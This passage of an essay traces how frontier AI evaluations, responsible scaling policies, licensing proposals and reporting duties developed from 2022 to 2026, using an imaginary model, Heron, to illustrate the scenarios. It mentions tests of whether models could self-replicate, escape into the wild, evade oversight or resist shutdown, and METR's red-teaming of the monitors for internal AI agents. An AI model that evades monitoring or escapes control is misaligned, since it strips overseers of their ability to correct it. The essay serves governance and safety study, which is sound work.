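Such testing did not immediately become routine. ARC's team also tested a Claude model before release in the first half of 2023, but as of May 2024, public information suggested that the team, by then called METR, had received no special access to unreleased models since. METR said it wanted formal access arrangements with developers but had none. Part of the difficulty was practical. One person involved in the work with Anthropic recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for the testers while the company was rebuilding its systems, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact.

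Other outside testers also had limited time or access. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave several groups a few weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off, but they could only send it prompts. Developers continued to hire red teamers, but each might spend about ten hours with a model, which can't replace testing by a specialist team whose tests took thousands of hours to build.

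METR now does far more work. METR's *Updates* lists pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In two three-week exercises, its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

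## To pass: when a test result decides what happens next

The GPT-4 trial showed that more outside testing does not by itself tie a launch to the results. A result can inform the developer, who then decides freely. It can also trigger a safeguard the developer chose beforehand, or block the next step until the developer meets some condition.

Suppose a new version of Heron, the imaginary model, solves 90 of the 200 hacking exercises, or 45 percent.

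If the result is only advisory, the testers report it to the company's managers. The head of security wants to wait, but the head of sales points out that a rival's model scores 44 percent and is already on the market. The company launches on schedule without breaking any rule.

Now suppose the company wrote down a trigger before the test. If the score reaches 40 percent, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use Heron for security work and run a filter that blocks attack code. The managers can't argue that the score doesn't matter this time. But once they have added both safeguards, the launch goes ahead, even if the filter is easy to get around.

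Under a rule that forbids launch, if Heron scores 40 percent or above, the company may not launch it until outside red teamers have spent ten working days trying to get attack code out of it and failed. The company cannot launch Heron as long as they keep succeeding.

Real policies often combine a trigger with a prohibition: the developer must add a safeguard, and must stop if it can't.

### From ARC's metrics to responsible scaling policies

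In September 2022, ARC's evaluation team aimed to create metrics that labs could use in commitments of the form "at capability X, train nothing larger until alignment standard Y is met". ARC was already building the kind of test needed to detect capability X, but nobody had a measure of alignment to use for standard Y. METR now describes the same formula with a "safety threshold" in place of the alignment standard. A safety threshold is much easier to meet, because a developer can make a model safer with good security and monitoring even if it can't tell whether the model is aligned.

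Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC's project, wrote in 2022 about who might enforce such standards. He imagined a monitoring body, anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency, that would track advanced AI projects and try to censure or shut down dangerous ones. He also compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which one runner's misstep could hurt everybody. If the comparison is right, one company's promise gives little protection unless somebody also monitors the others.

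The first promises came from individual companies. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

That September, METR, then still called ARC Evals, named the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The document defines such a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. A good policy would name the dangerous test results, the protections each one requires and the procedure for catching warning signs early. The developer would also have to be prepared to pause and to let outsiders check that it was keeping its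 commitments.

METR's example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to stop users from getting that help and have security strong enough to keep the weights from being stolen. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and stop building such models until its security improved.

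METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Karnofsky with help on the framing. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Some readers thought the proposal was meant as a substitute for regulation, so METR edited the page in October to rule out that reading.

### What triggered what at Anthropic

Anthropic (2023) put its own Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, a week before METR's page appeared. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it met either of two conditions:

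- Access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.
- It succeeded at least half the time, overall, on a set of tasks that showed early signs of autonomous replication.

Anthropic had developed the replication tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and a company's rule now covered the ability that ARC began studying in 2022. A model counted as level 3 even if it needed further work to show these abilities, as long as that work cost less than 1 percent of what its training had cost. Training a model to refuse therefore did not keep it out of level 3, since someone could remove the refusals for less than that.

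Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it feared a model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly missed the trigger at one check, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the dangerous level.

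| What happened | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|
| A model reached the trigger and level-3 security was ready | Activate the security, then continue training |
| A model reached the trigger and the security was not ready | Pause training and analyse the risk |
| The analysis showed that the test had been too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy before continuing |
| The analysis showed that the model was close to level 3 | Stay paused until the security was in place |
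| The model had already passed level 3 | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them |
| A model already on sale turned out to reach the trigger | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency |

These rules governed training. Deployment also carried a requirement to pass in the full sense, because Anthropic could deploy a level-3 model only if world-class experts attacked it, probably for many dozens of hours per subject, and failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

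Anthropic made all these decisions itself. Its staff ran the tests and judged whether a test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed level 3, the chief executive and the head of information security would join the discussion about deleting it. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made sure that the company followed the policy and reported each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic had spoken of outside evaluators in March, and ARC had helped to test an earlier model, but none of the policy's eight procedural commitments required an outside evaluator.

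The weakest point was the third row of the table, which let a company with a paused training run decide that the test was at fault and write another. The company needed some provision like this, because the early tests were crude and some would surely raise false alarms. But the people who decided whether an alarm was false worked for the company, which was losing money while the run was paused.

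In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". Another clause allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

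### What 51 experts agreed on

By the time of these policies, people close to the developers already supported most of what the policies contained. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run between 26 April and 8 May 2023, that invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what labs should do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent somewhat or strongly agreed with each of three central practices: assessing risks before deployment, evaluating dangerous capabilities, and commissioning third-party audits of models.

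On a scale from −2 to 2, the first two averaged 1.9 and audits averaged 1.8. The statement that a lab should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6. Lab employees gave it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, though the sample was so small that this difference could be chance. Telling a government before deployment averaged only 0.9. Support was therefore strongest for gathering information and somewhat weaker for acting on it or involving the government.

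Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and added some individuals, rather than selecting experts at random. They judged expertise by publications and jobs, but also considered who was available. Twenty-five respondents worked at labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though some may have counted in more than one group. The researchers acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew and had leaned strongly towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. They suggested that later surveys include safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, scholars who study technology and society, and more junior people. The survey can't show the views of any of these groups, of the public, or of AI researchers who consider the whole concern misguided.

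The wording also made agreement easy. Many of the statements came from things the labs already did or planned. One reviewer quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* saw this as a bias, since the labs were then endorsing their own practices and plans. The other reviewer objected that the answers showed agreement in principle and didn't reflect the trade-offs of real governance. An expert could endorse a pause without saying what score should trigger it, how long it should last, or whether it should hold if a competitor carried on. Schuett and colleagues listed some of these questions as open.

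### Why a bad result should bind

The main argument for deciding in advance what a test result will lead to is that a company's conflict of interest is strongest just before a launch. Test results are usually ambiguous enough for a manager who wants to go ahead to explain them away. Before the test, nobody knows whether the rule will block the launch, so the company can think more honestly about which results should block it.

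METR added the political argument that people who expect a catastrophe soon and people who think the worry is premature can support the same rule, since it stops development only if the tests find danger. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from October 2023, used a version of this argument against campaigners for a general pause. It called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and described it as a necessary first step and more concrete than the campaigners' proposal. A promise to obey a test is no use to someone who thinks the test will miss the danger, so the agreement depends on both sides trusting the tests, as METR recognised.

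Developers have often preferred not to let a test result settle the final decision. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks in which crossing a threshold requires safeguards, after which the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This lets developers correct for a badly written rule, but it also returns the decision to the people the rule was meant to constrain. ARC Evals, by contrast, argued in 2023 that if a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". At the time, ARC Evals was considering whether to certify companies that kept to voluntary standards.

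One objection is that the tests are too immature to base such decisions on. METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic's later experience supports the objection. When it revised its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing did not show the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

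Anthropic responded by changing how it treats unclear results. From October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it would add the safeguards, as it did for level 3 in May 2025 while still unsure whether they were needed. Immature tests are therefore a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, but not necessarily a reason to give up on binding rules. However, outsiders lose a fixed number they could easily check, such as "fewer than half the tasks". They have to decide instead whether the developer has made a good argument that the model is far from dangerous, and different judges may disagree.

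The 2024 revision also turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first chose did not call for level-3 protection. It may have been right, and a rule that can never change would preserve early mistakes. Still, it is awkward that the company relaxed the trigger that came most directly from outside evaluators.

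Others worry that a pass will give false assurance, since customers and officials may take "below the threshold" to mean "safe". Anthropic admitted in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. Its best protection was to let each pass expire at the next fourfold increase in effective compute or the next three-monthly check, so the company never had to claim that a model would stay safe indefinitely. In 2024 it lengthened the interval from three months to six, because teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. An expiry date doesn't help much if testers miss a dangerous capability the model already has, so a developer also needs safeguards that don't depend on the test being right.

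### The revision of February 2026

The most important objection to a voluntary rule is that a company will rewrite it when competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic's policy is a good test of this objection. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had described the promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the original policy.

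Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it as a general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses while less careful ones go ahead loses its influence and lets them set the pace. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

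Besides competition, Anthropic blamed its ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher levels that required protections no company could achieve alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, and it deserves some credit for openly changing the policy instead.

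The new version still requires delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
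| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait if it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Companies are most tempted to launch in that situation, which is the one Karnofsky had in mind with his minefield analogy.

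The 2023 footnote excluded the argument made by the head of sales at Heron's developer, but Anthropic's rules now allow a version of it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers already impose, it must publish its analysis of the competition and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the trust must approve. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. When a report on a highly capable model contains significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment, but the reviewer can't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

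METR had foreseen the problem in 2023. It suggested that a policy might let a developer keep scaling if other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. This is stricter than what Anthropic did, because the original rule would have stayed in force until a real emergency, and the company would have had to admit to breaking the rule.

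*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. This fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it concedes the objection, because a rule that a company can amend binds it only as long as the company is willing. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

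Before the revision, the policy led Anthropic to develop better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The level-3 standard required these filters, and Anthropic found that it could run them at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. The voluntary trigger worked when the safeguard was affordable, but Anthropic withdrew the prohibition before it had to comply at a level where doing so might have been ruinous. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, judged that the industry's frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It urged Anthropic to reverse part of the revision.

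### What companies do with outsiders' findings

Most outside evaluations are not tied to any such rule, so their effect depends on whether companies choose to respond. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often companies do. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. They classed 179 as significant risks.

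They found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Under this demanding definition, a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without naming the outsider who found it, would count as not having responded. Some companies probably did so, especially where an explanation would have helped attackers. The 86 percent therefore measures missing public evidence, and the true share of ignored findings could be much lower. But without public evidence, neither the public nor the outsider who reported a serious risk can usually learn whether anyone acted on it.

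The Belfer Center authors compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up checks. They also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, and that only one of those cases involved binding action.

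## What licensing proposals would have made developers submit

A company can amend its own safety policy and ignore an outside evaluator's warning. A licensing law would remove both freedoms because it forbids an activity until an official permits it, and the official may refuse.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, needs a licence to launch it. The company sends an agency its test results, including the score of 45 percent on the hacking exercises. The head of sales can still point out that a rival's model does just as well, but now has to convince an official who gains nothing from the sales. Heron stays off the market until the agency agrees, even if the agency is merely slow. The company has to show that Heron is safe enough, whereas without a licensing law the agency would have to discover the problem, probably after the launch, and show that the company had broken a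 rule. The agency can also revoke the licence later, for instance if customers find a way around the filters.

Under licensing, an overcautious official could also keep a harmless and useful model from everyone by refusing to license it. Much of the 2023 argument over licensing was about whether anyone knew enough to judge which models to refuse.

### Who would have needed permission

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that AI needed "a licensing regime" (quoted in Anderljung et al.). On 16 May Sam Altman brought the idea to a wider audience at another Senate hearing. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

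Nine days later Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer OpenAI used to train GPT-4, endorsed the call. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) added a second set of licences, for data centres. "Frontier AI Regulation", published in July by Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, put licensing first in the legislative framework they announced in September.

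| Proposal | Who needs permission | For what | What the applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Developers of models above a threshold of capability, or of training compute as a simpler stand-in | Development and release | The model passes specific tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors confirm that it meets the standards |
| Microsoft, May | Developers of "highly capable" models, and operators of the data centres they use | Training and deployment; running the data centre | Notice of large training runs, risk assessments, tests by internal and external experts, and checkpoints along the way; for data centres, digital and physical security |
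| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers of frontier models | Wide deployment, and possibly development | For deployment, risk assessments, outside scrutiny and safeguards that match the risk; for development, protection against theft and a risk assessment before training |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Companies developing general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Developing such models | Information about the models, and programmes for testing before deployment, risk management, data governance and incident reporting |

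GPT-4 itself would probably not have needed a licence under Altman's scheme. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence and not for what models could do at the time. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that licensing existing models might impose an excessive burden. By contrast, Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as an example of what they meant, as the copy in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* shows. (AGORA is a database of AI laws and proposals.)

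The data-centre licences Microsoft proposed would have helped a regulator find developers who had not applied for a licence. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing, so a licensed operator could report any customer whose use looked like a large training run. The regulator could then check whether that customer had a licence.

The proposals are more detailed about what developers should do than about what they should submit. Microsoft wanted "information flows" between companies and their regulator but didn't list the documents companies would provide. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside assessors' results either published or sent to a regulator, taking care with trade secrets and findings that could help attackers.

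The senators' outline framework would have companies register with an independent oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Crowell's *Oversight of AI* adds that this body could audit applicants. Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023), a company blog post, mentions tests before deployment. The senators did not specify which tests, or what result should make a company lose its licence.

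### Where the evidence requirements came from

At the May hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. The standards would include "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". His example was whether a model could copy itself and escape, or "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as PBS's *Watch live* quotes him. The rush transcript garbles these words.

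Altman called this an example "that we've used in the past", which almost certainly refers to ARC's trial of GPT-4. The part about escape is closer to ARC's 2022 hiring post than to its team's later definition, which left out the theft of weights. Altman also had other capabilities in mind. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing regime, Altman, speaking off the cuff, named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He did not mention replication in that answer.

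The audits Altman proposed would have gone well beyond the GPT-4 trial. He wanted experts to judge whether a model met "stated safety thresholds", which requires a written standard. In his opening statement, he told the senators that OpenAI already engaged outsiders for "independent audits" before releases. That description was too generous, at least for GPT-4, the best-known example, because METR later said that nobody should consider it to have audited that model.

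Microsoft relied on the trial more openly. In its blueprint, it raised the worry that a very capable model might work around the emergency brakes built into it. It then said that "qualified third-party experts" from ARC had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade oversight and become hard to shut down, and had found that neither could. Microsoft linked to ARC's own account and backed its call for more research, but left out OpenAI's caveat that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version, with fine-tuning by ARC. Within ten weeks, a preliminary result was being used as reassurance in a policy paper. Microsoft did not conclude that the result made regulation unnecessary, and argued that the industry needed a general commitment to such tests and that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint.

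The citations in "Frontier AI Regulation" lead to much of the practice described in earlier sections. Anderljung and colleagues cite ARC Evals' update of March 2023 where they explain how testers try to elicit a dangerous capability. They cite the GPT-4 System Card for several purposes:

- as evidence that testers had looked for some severe capabilities in existing models;
- as an example of judging a model by what it adds to information that people can already get;
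- as an example of outside scrutiny, along with the DALL-E 2 red team and Anthropic's study with crowdworkers.

They also cite "Model evaluation for extreme risks", the audits by Raji and Buolamwini, and the 2022 recommendations by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which they thought might become formal standards.

Some of the proposed requirements seem to address problems with the GPT-4 trial, in which ARC had worked without the final model and under a confidentiality agreement. Outside testers should have enough access to test under conditions close to real use, including the features customers would get. They should also have enough time and money, because shallow testing gives false assurance. The results should reach the public or a regulator, and outsiders should be able to check updates quickly before release.

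Anderljung and colleagues also proposed rules for acting on the evidence, which the trial had lacked:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely, even after later improvements | Deploy without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Restrict transfers of the weights and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
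| Some uses are dangerous and others safe | Deploy with safeguards, such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably control | Do not deploy; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

The example in the second row is an assistant that can read and summarise large amounts of biology research but cannot produce new insights. The fourth row covers an assistant that can design a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic and order its manufacture. Both examples are easy to classify, and the hard cases lie between them. The authors also suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months after deployment.

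"Frontier AI Regulation" shared authors as well as text with earlier work on evaluations. Seven of its 24 authors had also written "Model evaluation for extreme risks", including Markus Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung. Its authors also included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who had led the 2020 report that recommended audits and red teams, and Shahar Avin, that report's second author. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was an author too, as was Jonas Schuett, who led the survey of experts on good practice. The paper uses the survey's results to show support for its standards. Neither Beth Barnes nor Paul Christiano was an author, but the paper thanks Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC's project.

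This is good evidence that the testing requirements developed from earlier practice. The paper's citations are not independent confirmation that the practice was sound, since several authors were citing their own or their colleagues' work.

### Drugs, aircraft and Europe's 2021 proposal

The idea of a power to refuse came from other regulated industries. No AI developer had given an outsider a veto, but governments had long required permission to sell medicines, fly passengers, run banks and build nuclear reactors. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it.

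Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs before a company introduces something to "a hundred million people". The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine the argument. Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall a product. Altman had described tests for models to pass, whereas Marcus would have relied more on the developer's overall case. Before the hearing, in a January 2023 poll that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

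Drug approval is an imperfect model for licensing AI. A company seeks approval for a medicine to treat a particular condition, so its trials can compare benefits and side effects in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose AI system has no single use, and some of the worst dangers come from people who deliberately misuse it.

Aviation was a precedent for licensing development. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before test flights and operate under restrictions, because a flight can hurt people even if the aircraft never goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues made the same argument about AI models, which could be stolen or which staff could misuse before launch. They also cited the American rules for dangerous germs and toxins, which require laboratories to register with the government, screen people for security risks and submit to inspections.

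Microsoft borrowed from banking rules that require banks to check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. It wanted similar duties for companies that provide powerful models or the computing to run them. Microsoft said its promise to have experts from outside the product team test high-risk systems before deployment also followed a practice in financial services.

The closest precedent in AI law was the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021. It would have required a company to complete a "conformity assessment" before putting a high-risk system on the market. The company would have to document the system and show that it met legal requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company could do the assessment itself. Some others, including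 certain remote facial recognition systems, would involve an outside body.

The Commission had therefore proposed compulsory checks on AI before release more than a year before ARC's trial, but it tied them to a system's intended use. Christina Montgomery, who represented IBM at the Senate hearing, supported this approach and called it "precision regulation". Anderljung and colleagues thought it would miss some severe risks, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all of the model's users or abilities.

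The idea of licensing AI development came from older regulation, as did permission, revocation, registration and inspections. AI developers and ARC supplied the content of the tests, mainly a list of dangerous capabilities and the use of expert red teamers to look for them. The proposals might well have existed without ARC's trial, but they would have been less specific about what the developer of a dangerous general-purpose model should have to show.

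### The objections and the replies

Critics feared that licensing would protect the companies already leading the field. Large companies can pay for lawyers and testers, and withstand months of delay, more easily than new ones can. Jeremy Howard, whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for his comments, argued the same month that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. OpenAI and Microsoft, two likely licence holders, added to this fear by asking for the scheme.

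Altman anticipated the objection that licensing would favour incumbents, and proposed exempting start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller applicants and powers to stop licence holders from abusing their position. To keep companies from capturing the regulator, they suggested making officials wait before taking industry jobs, giving the regulator independent expertise and involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. These measures would help, but a newcomer would lose the exemption once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders, and would then need a licence, which the incumbents would already have.

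A licence that requires developers to monitor a model and be able to withdraw it is hard to reconcile with publishing the model's weights. Altman said he did not want to stop the open-source community. Anderljung and colleagues called open release a potentially important public good that lowers costs and lets academics hold developers to account, but they compared the most capable models to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company can fix them. Anderljung and colleagues argued that developers should likewise hold back dangerous models until there is a safe way to release them.

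They also noticed that somebody could download an exempt open model and train it further until it passed the compute threshold. One possible remedy was to put minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. This would close the loophole but also cover some of the developers the threshold was supposed to spare, so defenders of open models had reason to doubt that the exemption would last.

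The hardest objection to answer was that there was no agreed test for refusing a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to settle key definitions before it could license AI companies properly. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods". They wanted future evaluations to be standardised across models, depend less on the tester's judgement, and give strong evidence of whether a model has a dangerous capability. ARC's trial of GPT-4 did not meet any of these criteria well enough for an official to defend a refusal in court.

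They proposed developing the standards first and reserving licensing for models that might pose severe risks, if other rules seemed inadequate. Acting too early could write poor tests into law. Microsoft proposed using a compute threshold at first to decide who needed a licence, then replacing it with a capability threshold. Neither proposal specifies which test results should lead to a refusal. Deploying uncertain cases under restrictions would give officials a third option, but they would still have to decide whether a result was uncertain or alarming. Anthropic later faced this problem with its biology tests.

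IBM objected to the agency as well as the licence. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to act on the risks in their own fields, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Hirono replied that regulating by use alone would be hard, because a person can use the same system to write a joke or commit election fraud. She wasn't convinced by licensing either, because she could not picture a scheme that would cover such a vast technology.

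Anderljung and colleagues raised two further objections themselves. The first was that developers might move to countries with looser rules. To discourage this, they suggested applying the rules to any model available in a country, wherever its developer is based, since companies would not want to lose the customers. They had a less complete answer to the second objection, that a government could abuse its power by blocking models for political ends. They called for checks and balances but left their design to others.

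### What became of licensing

Support for licensing continued through the autumn of 2023. In July Microsoft (2023) included support for licensing in a list of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* then praised the senators' framework as "a sensible balance" between protection and innovation. Microsoft's October submission for a British summit on AI safety, summarised in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), backed coordinated licensing around the world. It also described a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before release, so the two companies still decided for themselves whether to release them.

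Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA still listed the framework as proposed a year after it was announced. In May 2025 Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. By late 2026 the United States still had no federal licence for frontier models. The executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report information but not to obtain permission.

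Voluntary testing took on part of the role proposed for licensing. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let American and British government institutes test their models before deployment. These tests supply some of the evidence that Microsoft's blueprint had called for, but because they are voluntary, the institutes cannot withhold a licence from a developer.

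Illinois has come closest among the American states to Altman's third request, enacting a law that requires annual independent audits where outside scrutiny had been voluntary. But a developer may launch several models between audits, and an audit can check whether a company follows its stated procedures without testing a new model for dangerous capabilities. California's 2026 laws regulate AI auditors themselves. Such rules can make audit reports more trustworthy, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed, but even a trustworthy report does not stop a launch unless somebody has the power to act on it.

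Under the European Union's final AI Act, a developer does not need the European Commission's permission to put a general-purpose model on the market, so the Commission would normally intervene later than a licensing authority would. The Commission can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to it. It can then require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

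If Heron's developer launched in July and the Commission found a serious risk in September, the Commission could order Heron off the European market. The Commission would have to justify that order, whereas a licensing agency could have withheld approval until the developer justified the launch. Two months of use might do little harm if Heron ran only on the company's servers, but if the developer had published the weights, the order could not recover copies already downloaded.

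## What reporting duties made developers disclose

A duty to report only requires a developer to give the government information. A licence would require it to get permission before launching a model, and a duty to be tested would require it to let someone else examine the model.

Heron, the imaginary model, scored 45 percent on the hacking exercises. Under a licensing law, its developer would have to submit the score and wait for approval before launching. Under a duty to be tested, outsiders would run the exercises, so the developer couldn't leave out a bad result, but it could launch the next day unless another rule prevented it. Under a duty to report, the developer could run the exercises itself, send the score to the government and launch the same day. If that duty covered only tests the developer had chosen to run, it would have nothing to report about Heron's hacking ability if it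 had never tested it.

A report can still be useful, because an official who reads about Heron's score can warn hospitals to update their software or look for another law to use against the company. Governments also need to know which models exist and what their developers have found before they can write sensible licensing rules. In 2023 the US government first collected promises from developers, then chose a reporting duty, the lightest of the three.

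### What seven companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The first, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies would draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases and pay significant attention to five subjects:

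- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'";
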